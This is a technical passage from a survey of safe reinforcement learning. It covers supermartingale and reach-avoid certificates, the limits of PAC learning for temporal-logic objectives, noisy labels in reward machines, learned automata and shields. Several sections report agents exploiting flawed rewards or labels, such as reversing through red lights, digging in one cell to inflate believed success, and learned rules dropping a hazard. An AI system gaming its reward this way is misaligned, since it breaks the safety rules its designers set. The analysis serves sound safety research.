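The simplest case is a ranking function, which proves that a program finishes. It gives each state a value that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. The automaton's hop count alone is not a ranking function, because it stays at 2 while the robot walks to the shelf. But the designer can pair it with the number of moves to the next event and compare pairs by their first number, using the second only to break ties. The pair goes from (2, 2) to (2, 1), and then to (1, 40) when the robot picks up the parcel,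 which is a fall because the first number is lower. These pairs cannot fall forever, so a robot whose pair falls at every step must deliver the parcel.

When moves can fail, no policy may be able to lower the value at every step, but the value can still fall on average. Let $V$ be a non-negative function of the state that falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in expectation at every step until success. Then the expected time to success is at most

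$$\frac{V(s_0)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $V$ starts at 12 and falls by at least 0.5 per step on average, the robot needs at most 24 steps on average. More steps would push the average value of $V$ below zero, but $V$ is never negative. By Markov's inequality, the probability of needing 240 steps or more is at most 10%.

For safety, $V$ must be a supermartingale, meaning that it never rises in expectation. Suppose $V$ is non-negative, starts at 1 and is at least 20 in every violating state. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, those runs alone would bring the average above 1. The violation probability is therefore at most 5%, even over an endless run.

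Here is such a function for the robot that crosses the two hot cells:

| State | $V$ | Average $V$ after one step |
|---|---|---|
| (0, h0) | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 |
| (1, h1) | 1 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 |
| (2, h2) | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| (1, h2) | 5 | 5 |
| (3, h0), where the run ends | 0 | 0 |
| any violation | 5 | 5 |

The average value after one step never exceeds the current value, so the probability of a violation is at most 20%. The exact probability is 19%. Checking the table requires one short calculation per row, without solving a system of equations, and the same reasoning works when there are infinitely many states.

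### Why a shaping potential is not a certificate

A function that meets these conditions is a certificate, because anyone who knows the dynamics can use it to verify the claim. Potential-based shaping imposes no such conditions. Any bounded potential, even one that rises as the agent approaches failure, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The same potential can be used with every policy, whereas a certificate applies to only one.

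The hop count fails as a certificate even for simple rules. Suppose a designer scores danger as 0 in h0, 1 in h1, 2 in h2 and 3 in h3. The score rises whenever the robot enters the heat, so it violates the supermartingale condition even if the robot always leaves safely.

No other choice of scores for the four automaton states would help with the two hot cells. The step into cell 1 requires $V(\text{h1}) \le V(\text{h0})$, the next step requires $V(\text{h2}) \le V(\text{h1})$, and the step from (2, h2) requires $0.9\,V(\text{h0}) + 0.1\,V(\text{h3}) \le V(\text{h2})$. Together these conditions imply $V(\text{h3}) \le V(\text{h0})$, so the bound is 100% or more, which is useless. The table above avoids this by giving (1, h2) and (2, h2) different values. A certificate usually has to depend on the environment as well as the automaton.

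For tasks, an optimal value function is not enough either. The countdown that So and colleagues add to it is a ranking function because it falls by one at every step.

### Certificates for neural policies

For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, nobody can write out a table of values. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a neural network to represent $V$. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), combines the conditions for progress and safety. It proves that a system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe region, with probability at least $p$, if $V$ is

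- at least 0 everywhere,
- at most 1 in every initial state,
- at least $1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state, and
- lower by at least some $\varepsilon > 0$ after each step, on average, from every state outside the target where $V$ is at most $1/(1-p)$.

For $p = 0.95$, the threshold $1/(1-p)$ is 20. The strict fall prevents the system from staying between the target and the threshold forever.

A learner and a verifier work in turns. The learner trains the policy and $V$ together, with a loss for breaking the conditions at sampled states. The verifier then has to check the conditions at every state, including those between the samples. It lays a grid over the state space and requires a larger fall at each grid point:

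$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\text{next state})\big] < V(x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the spacing of the grid. The Lipschitz constants $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the certificate, the dynamics and the policy can change between nearby states. If $L_V = 10$ and the other two are 1, then $K = 30$, and a spacing of 0.01 requires $V$ to fall by more than 0.3. If the check fails at a state, the verifier passes that state to the learner as a counterexample, and both continue with a finer grid.

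Žikelić and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and a time limit of three hours. They compared RASMs with an older kind of certificate that proves only that the system reaches its target, from which they derived a safety bound afterwards. The table shows the highest probability of success that each method could prove:

| System | RASM | Older certificate |
|---|---|---|
| linear system in two dimensions | 93.3% | 83.4% |
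| inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| steering between two obstacles | 90.4% | none |

These figures are lower bounds, so the policies may be safer. In a second experiment, the policies had only 20 rounds of initial training instead of 100. With the policy held fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three systems. When it could also adjust the policy, it proved lower bounds of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still failed on the pendulum. Those certificates apply only to the adjusted policies. Because the fixed policies were deliberately undertrained, the experiment does not show how often the method could certify a good policy without changing it. A failed search also doesn't prove that a policy is unsafe.

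High probabilities are hard to certify because $V$ must increase so much between the initial states and the unsafe region. For 99.9999%, it must rise from 1 to a million, which leads to large Lipschitz constants and a very fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) have the network represent the logarithm of the certificate instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. With this and a better way of bounding the constants, they consistently verified policies at 99.9999%. Testing could not realistically support that figure, since it would take about three million episodes without a violation.

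The grid remains the main obstacle to larger systems. With 100 points per axis, it has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that change continuously and must also stay in the target region, but its example is again an inverted pendulum. All these methods need the system's dynamics for the final check, and a certificate is no longer valid if the dynamics change. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how much of the guarantee a designer can keep after such a change.

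### Chains of tasks and endless tasks

A delivery consists of several reach-avoid tasks in a row. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) turns such a specification into a graph without cycles, where vertices are regions and edges are reach-avoid tasks. Its algorithm, CLAPS, trains a policy and a RASM for each edge it needs, then joins the policies along a path.

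The probability guarantees for the edges multiply along the path. Five edges guaranteed at 95% each give only 77% in total, and a total of 95% requires about 99% per edge. Žikelić and colleagues therefore prove a tighter bound for each edge by showing that a RASM also falls by a constant factor on average, for example to 99% of its value at each step. If $V$ cannot rise from 1 to 20 in fewer than 50 steps, the violation bound shrinks from 5% to $0.99^{50} \times 5\% \approx 3\%$. They tested CLAPS in one environment, a set of nine rooms with random disturbances. The graph can express sequences of tasks and alternatives between them, but not tasks that recur forever.

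The hot-zone rule causes a different problem because it violates the grid check's assumption that a small change in the state leads to a small change in the next state. At the border of the hot zone, a tiny shift in position can send the automaton to h1 instead of h0. A certificate for such a rule needs a separate function for each automaton state, and the verifier has to check both outcomes along the border.

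*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificates for omega-regular properties, the class of properties that automata on infinite traces can express. For the patrolling robot, $V$ may rise by a limited amount at each visit to the charger but must fall by at least $\varepsilon$ on average at every other step. If the robot stopped visiting the charger, $V$ would have to keep falling forever, which a non-negative function cannot do. So the robot returns infinitely often with probability 1.

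A robot with a small risk of failure on every round cannot meet this standard, and many other systems succeed only with some probability below 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives the first certificate that proves a lower bound on the probability of satisfying an omega-regular property. It defines the certificate on the product of the system and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) returns to properties that hold with probability 1 and relaxes the requirement that the function be non-negative. In its experiments, this substantially raised the share of problems for which a program found a certificate.

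These programs search for the coefficients of polynomials of a fixed form instead of training a network. Abate and colleagues prove that their search finds a certificate and a controller of the chosen form whenever they exist, provided the model's averages are also polynomials. Henzinger and colleagues' programs likewise need dynamics and controllers that polynomial inequalities can describe. A network with hundreds of units is too complicated to describe this way in practice, so the certificates that cover the most rules are not yet available for policies trained with deep reinforcement learning.

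### What no learner can guarantee

Model checkers and certificates use known dynamics. An agent that must learn the dynamics from experience faces a limit that no algorithm can remove. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) examine when an objective is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable. This requires a learner that finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability in any environment. The number of samples it needs may depend on the formula, the number of states and actions, and the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

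Yang and colleagues prove that a formula in linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Deliver within 30 steps" meets this condition. The hot-zone rule does not, because a robot that has obeyed the rule for a million steps can still break it. "Eventually deliver" does not either, because the delivery can always come later.

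The proof uses pairs of almost identical environments. In one of them, action $a_1$ leads to a good state with probability $p$ and $a_2$ leads to a bad state with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the other environment, the two actions swap roles. Until the agent has left the initial state at least once, it can only guess which action is right. To succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both environments, it needs at least

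$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 1,600 samples for $p = 0.001$ and 1.6 million for $p = 0.000001$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms with values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

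Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications as a class. They trace this to a lack of robustness: a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can make the worst policy look like the best. Suppose a robot can wait forever in one of two rooms. One never floods, and the other floods with a probability of one in a million per step. The probability of staying safe forever is 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, but 10,000 steps in the second room have only a 1% chance of including a flood.

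Discounted rewards are robust in this sense because events far in the future barely affect them. But they can favour the wrong policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 for success, a route that always succeeds after 500 steps is worth 0.007, while one that succeeds half the time after 10 steps is worth 0.45. Alur and colleagues prove that any discounted rewards chosen without knowing the transition probabilities will lead to such errors in at least one environment.

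The limits do not apply under stronger assumptions or weaker goals. A designer can require safety for only the first 1,000 steps, which makes the objective PAC-learnable but guarantees nothing about later steps. An algorithm can also report the best accuracy it has reached, although it may fail to reach any. RECREG assumes that any excessive risk shows up within a limited horizon, which excludes the environments used in the impossibility proofs.

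Perez and colleagues assume that the learner knows the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$ or an upper bound on it. Their algorithm then needs only polynomially many samples, but the polynomial can be large. With 1,600 product states and $T = 1{,}000$, the algorithm must estimate every transition probability to within about six billionths to come within 6 percentage points of the best success probability. A designer who knows only the smallest non-zero transition probability can use the paper's upper bound on $T$, but this is even less practical. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound exceeds 700 billion steps.

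The guarantee covers the policy that this algorithm returns, not the robot's behaviour during learning. To encourage exploration, the algorithm treats any action it has not yet tried often enough as certain to succeed. Even if a robot in h2 has found a way out of the heat with a 98% chance of success, it will therefore wait in the hot cell, and break the rule, until it has collected the required number of samples.

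## Wrong labels and wrong automata

A certificate or model checker takes the labels as given. If a heat sensor misses a hot cell, the proof still holds for the labels the sensor reported, but the robot may have broken the rule. Everything else a program computes from the automaton state has the same weakness.

### One missed label

Suppose the delivery robot spends four steps in a row in the hot zone, and its sensor misses the third.

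| Step | True state | Sensor reading | Tracked state | Tracked distance to violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1 | hot | h1 | 2 |
| 2 | h2 | hot | h2 | 1 |
| 3 | h3 (violated) | cool | h0 | 3 |
| 4 | h3 | hot | h1 | 2 |

The robot breaks the rule at step 3, but the tracked automaton returns to h0 and the distance to violation jumps from 1 to 3, so the program assigns no cost. With potentials of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it adds 1.7 to the reward because the robot appears to have left the heat, when it should have deducted 1.0. If the robot stays where it is, the automaton registers a violation only at step 6.

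A shield would normally block the third hot step, but not if the sensor had missed the second. The tracked state would then be h0, and the shield would let the robot stay when it had to leave at once. Reward, cost and shield all depend on the same automaton state, so an error in that state affects all three.

The harm from wrong labels depends on the rule. Suppose the sensor misses 5% of hot steps and reports heat on 1% of cool ones, with independent errors. It reports all three steps of a violation with probability $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$, so the automaton overlooks about one three-step violation in seven. Three cool steps are mistaken for a violation only once in a million times. The diver rule in Seaquest is more sensitive to errors, because the deadline never starts if the pickup is missed once.

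### A belief over automaton states

A program can allow for such errors by keeping a belief $b(q)$, the probability that the automaton is in state $q$. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give this belief to a neural policy in place of a single automaton state. After each reading, the program updates it by

$$b'(q') = \sum_q \sum_{\sigma:\,\delta(q,\sigma)=q'} b(q)\,P(\sigma),$$

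where $P(\sigma)$ is the probability that the true label is $\sigma$, given the reading.

This probability depends on how common the event is as well as on the sensor. In one of the paper's examples, 2 of 108 cells contain a coffee machine, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not a machine is present. Over one visit to each cell, the sensor averages 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false alarms, so a detection is correct only 65% of the time.

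The distance becomes an average over the belief, $\sum_q b(q)\,d(q)$. Suppose the robot is known to be in h2 and the next reading is "cool", with a 10% chance that the cell is hot. The belief is then 0.9 for h0 and 0.1 for h3, and the average distance to violation is $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.7$. This looks much safer than the distance of 1 a step earlier, even though there is a 10% chance that the robot has just broken the rule. For a shield, a better measure would be the belief in h3, or the smallest distance among states with more than, say, 1% belief.

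Parac and colleagues shape rewards with a potential averaged over the belief. Each automaton state's potential is the number of states minus its distance to acceptance, with a large number replacing the failure state's infinite distance. The choice of that number matters more with a belief than with a known state. If it is 1,000, a 1% probability of failure lowers the average by about 10, while completing a stage raises it by 1.

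### Repeated readings of the same place

The update treats every reading as new evidence. In another of the paper's examples, an agent bumps into a wall beside a coffee machine and gets the same reading three times. Its belief that it has the coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues report that this had little effect in their experiments.

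It had a large effect in other experiments. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three ways of tracking the automaton. One takes the most likely label as true, one makes the independent updates above, and one trains a recurrent network to predict the automaton state from the whole history. In three of their four environments, the agents behaved as follows:

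| Task | Most likely label | Independent updates | Learned belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| dig up gold and deliver it | delivers worthless pyrite | digs in the same cell repeatedly | digs in several cells |
| fetch a package past a traffic light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| clean a kitchen before leaving | cleans it | stays outside | cleans it |

In the traffic light example, the safety rule fails because of its labels. The agent's camera faces forward, so the agent cannot see the light when it reverses into the junction. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "no violation", however often the agent crosses. The agent receives the penalty for running a red light only when it gets home, and the tracked state does not indicate beforehand that the penalty is coming.

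In the kitchen task, each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of already being done. If the agent updates its belief independently at each step, its belief that a given chore is done reaches $1-(2/3)^{10} \approx 98\%$ after ten steps outside the door, so it has no reason to go in.

Independent updates also cannot lower the probability assigned to a violation, because belief moves only along the automaton's edges and no edge leads out of h3. If a doubtful reading puts 10% of the belief there, that 10% stays there even if a later camera image proves the cell was cool. Li and colleagues prove that, when the agent cannot observe the full state, only the learned belief can always match the true probabilities.

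Agents using the learned belief performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four environments, while agents that ignored the automaton made little progress. However, the network that computes the belief was trained on 2,000 episodes per environment with the true automaton states included. If violations are rare in that data, the network has few examples of the violation state, which matters most for safety.

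### Learning the automaton from traces

The automaton may also be unknown. ISA, the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, learns it while the agent trains. ISA records the labels of each run as a trace, along with whether the run succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. A logic-programming system then searches for the smallest automaton that classifies every recorded trace correctly. The agent uses this automaton until the automaton misclassifies a new trace. ISA then adds that trace to the examples and searches again. Agents trained this way earned about as much reward as agents given a handcrafted automaton.

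Here is how such a search would approach the hot-zone rule:

| Examples so far | Smallest automata that fit |
|---|---|
| only legal runs | one state, with no violation possible |
| also: three hot steps in a row are a violation | two states; any hot step is a violation |
| also: one or two hot steps are legal | four states; some count hot steps in a row, others count all hot steps |
| also: hot, hot, cool, hot is legal | four states; counting all hot steps no longer fits |

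In the first row, the distance to violation is infinite and a shield would block nothing. The learner cannot infer the rule until the robot has broken it or someone has supplied an example of a violation. Simulated violations or handwritten traces could serve as examples, but the designer must already know the rule at least well enough to recognize a violation.

Only another violation reveals that an automaton is too permissive. A legal run that the automaton rejects would reveal that it is too strict, but a shield can prevent that run. For example, if the automaton counts all hot steps, the shield blocks the third hot step even after a cool step, so the robot never produces the trace in the last row.

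The usual way of preparing traces would make this search fail anyway. Following earlier work that includes ISA, Parac and colleagues shorten each trace by deleting empty labels and then consecutive repeats. One hot step, which is legal, and three in a row, which are a violation, both become {hot}, so no automaton can classify both correctly. The shortened traces suit tasks defined by the order of events, but not rules that count steps.

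The smallest automaton can also leave out a necessary event. If the office door opens only for an agent that has already been to the coffee machine, every successful trace has coffee before the office. An automaton that checks only for the office then fits all the data. Its initial state is at distance 1 from acceptance instead of 2, so getting the coffee does not count as progress.

### Learning from noisy traces

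ISA requires an exact fit, so it treats sensor errors as part of the task. Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, draws ten possible traces from each noisy one and gives each distinct trace a weight. The learner may leave a trace unexplained if this makes the automaton simpler, but it incurs a penalty equal to the trace's weight. The learner searches again when the belief at the end of recent episodes agrees too poorly with their actual outcomes. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), an earlier version of this work, stored its values in tables, so it worked only in discrete environments.

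The experiments used an office gridworld and a continuous environment with moving coloured balls. In the main comparison, only the sensors for the first events in a task were noisy. The last two columns show the alternatives, ISA and PPO with a recurrent network.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA with noise | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, then office | matches a handcrafted automaton | much worse | never reliable |
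| coffee and mail, then office | matches it | much worse | fails |
| four places in order | worse at the highest noise level | fails | fails |
| three balls in order | close to it | much worse | slow |
| three balls, partly in order | matches it | much worse | slow, but succeeds |
| four balls in order | succeeds | fails even without noise | no progress |

At the highest noise level, the sensors have a "confidence" of 0.8, which the paper's sensor model implies is the probability that a detection is correct. With two coffee cells among 108, a sensor reaches that figure if it is right on about 99.5% of steps. Such a sensor misses the coffee on only about one visit in 200, so the experiments mainly test false alarms, whereas missed labels matter more for a hazard. The results are average returns, so they do not show how often the agents broke a rule.

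At a confidence of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five, because error-free traces became rare. On the four-place task, the search for automata took 27% of the running time on average and 75% in the worst case.

### Shields built on a learned model

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), the designer supplies the safety formula and the program learns a model of the environment. It arranges the recorded traces in a tree and merges branches whose futures do not differ significantly in a statistical test. The result is a small MDP that contains only safety-relevant observations. The program computes a shield from this model and the formula, lets the agent explore with the shield, and repeats the process with the new traces.

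The first model has a single state, and the first shield allows every action. Tappler and colleagues say that without knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, nothing can rule out violations during exploration. In their slippery gridworlds, later shields prevented many violations.

As with counterfactual replay, the program can predict a hot-zone violation from legal visits to the heat alone, but it cannot predict a step into lava until the agent has taken one. If there are only a few traces, a test may also find no difference between the edge of a hot room and its middle, and the program may then merge them and overestimate the chance of escape.

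The shield measures risk relative to the best available action. It blocks an action if

$$\text{val}(s,a) < \lambda \max_{a'} \text{val}(s,a'),$$

where val is the greatest probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps after the action. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the shield requires at least 0.891 where the best action offers 0.99, but only 0.45 where the best offers 0.5. In the middle of the wide hot room, where the best value is 0, it allows everything. The rule always leaves the agent at least one action, but it does not cap the total risk.

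### Rules that miss their purpose

Even with perfect labels, a formula may not express what its author meant. Goodall and Belardinelli's printed gridworld formula is true of every trace, so its automaton has no reachable violating state. A search from the initial state would quickly reveal this. The search would not reveal a sensor that never reports heat, because the automaton still has a path to h3, even though the robot's labels never trigger it. To find such errors, testers can check whether every fact in the formula becomes true at least once in trial runs.

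A learned automaton can omit a hazard because including it adds a larger penalty than ignoring it. Parac and colleagues describe a task that an agent completes by reaching either A or B. The traces have a total weight of 10, divided equally between A and B, and an extra edge adds a penalty of 6. Ignoring B adds a penalty of only 5, so the learner leaves it out. As more traces arrive, the weights shift and the learner can keep switching between an automaton for A and one for B forever, though each switch eventually needs exponentially more traces. If A and B were two ways to fail, the learner would leave one hazard out of the rule for the same reason. In the main experiments, the traces had a total weight of 3,200 and the program discarded any trace with a weight below 2. It would therefore discard a kind of accident that accounts for less than 1/1,600 of the total weight.

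The agent can also earn reward without finishing the task. Prob-IRM sets the reward to the rise in believed success minus the rise in believed failure. Suppose the agent digs ten times in a cell that has a 30% chance of containing gold. Treating the digs as independent raises its belief that it has gold to $1-0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$, so delivering the contents would earn 0.97, although the true chance of success is still 30%. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training with the true rewards.

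A related failure occurred in one of Parac and colleagues' experiments. When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the handcrafted automaton did worse than the learned one. The handcrafted automaton has a direct edge from the initial state to success, and false alarms moved a little belief along it at every step. The program ends an episode when the belief in success or failure reaches 50%, so some runs could end before the agent had delivered anything. The learned automaton accumulated this false belief more slowly.

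A reward can also set the wrong penalty for failure. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) plans routes for a robot that has only probabilities for what each place contains. The robot identifies nearby places exactly and replans as it goes, which prevents it from waiting forever for something that is not there. The penalty is $\beta$ for each step and $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ for entering the failure sink. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a run that fails has a discounted total of −10 no matter when it fails, the same as a run that never finishes. The planner therefore chooses any chance of success over waiting safely, even when failure is almost certain.

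### Rules in plain language and labels from a language model

Some specification errors arise because few people can write temporal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) lets people write the rules in English, for example "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass". One neural network processes the sentence and marks the forbidden cells in the agent's view, using a recurrent layer to track past events. A second network chooses the actions. On new tasks with sentences not seen in training, the agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the baselines and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. However, unlike an automaton, a recurrent layer has no explicit steps towards a violation that could be counted, and nobody can check what rule the network has derived from the sentence.

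A language model can instead provide the labels and leave the rule to an automaton. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, pictures of the traffic-light environment and asked for the colour of the agent's cell. They used its answers to track the reward machine through 100 recorded runs. The resulting beliefs about its state were nearly as accurate as those from a network trained on the true labels. This setup measures progress through the task, but they did not use the labels to train a policy or block actions. A better image model would not help when the agent reverses into the junction, because the light is not in the picture.
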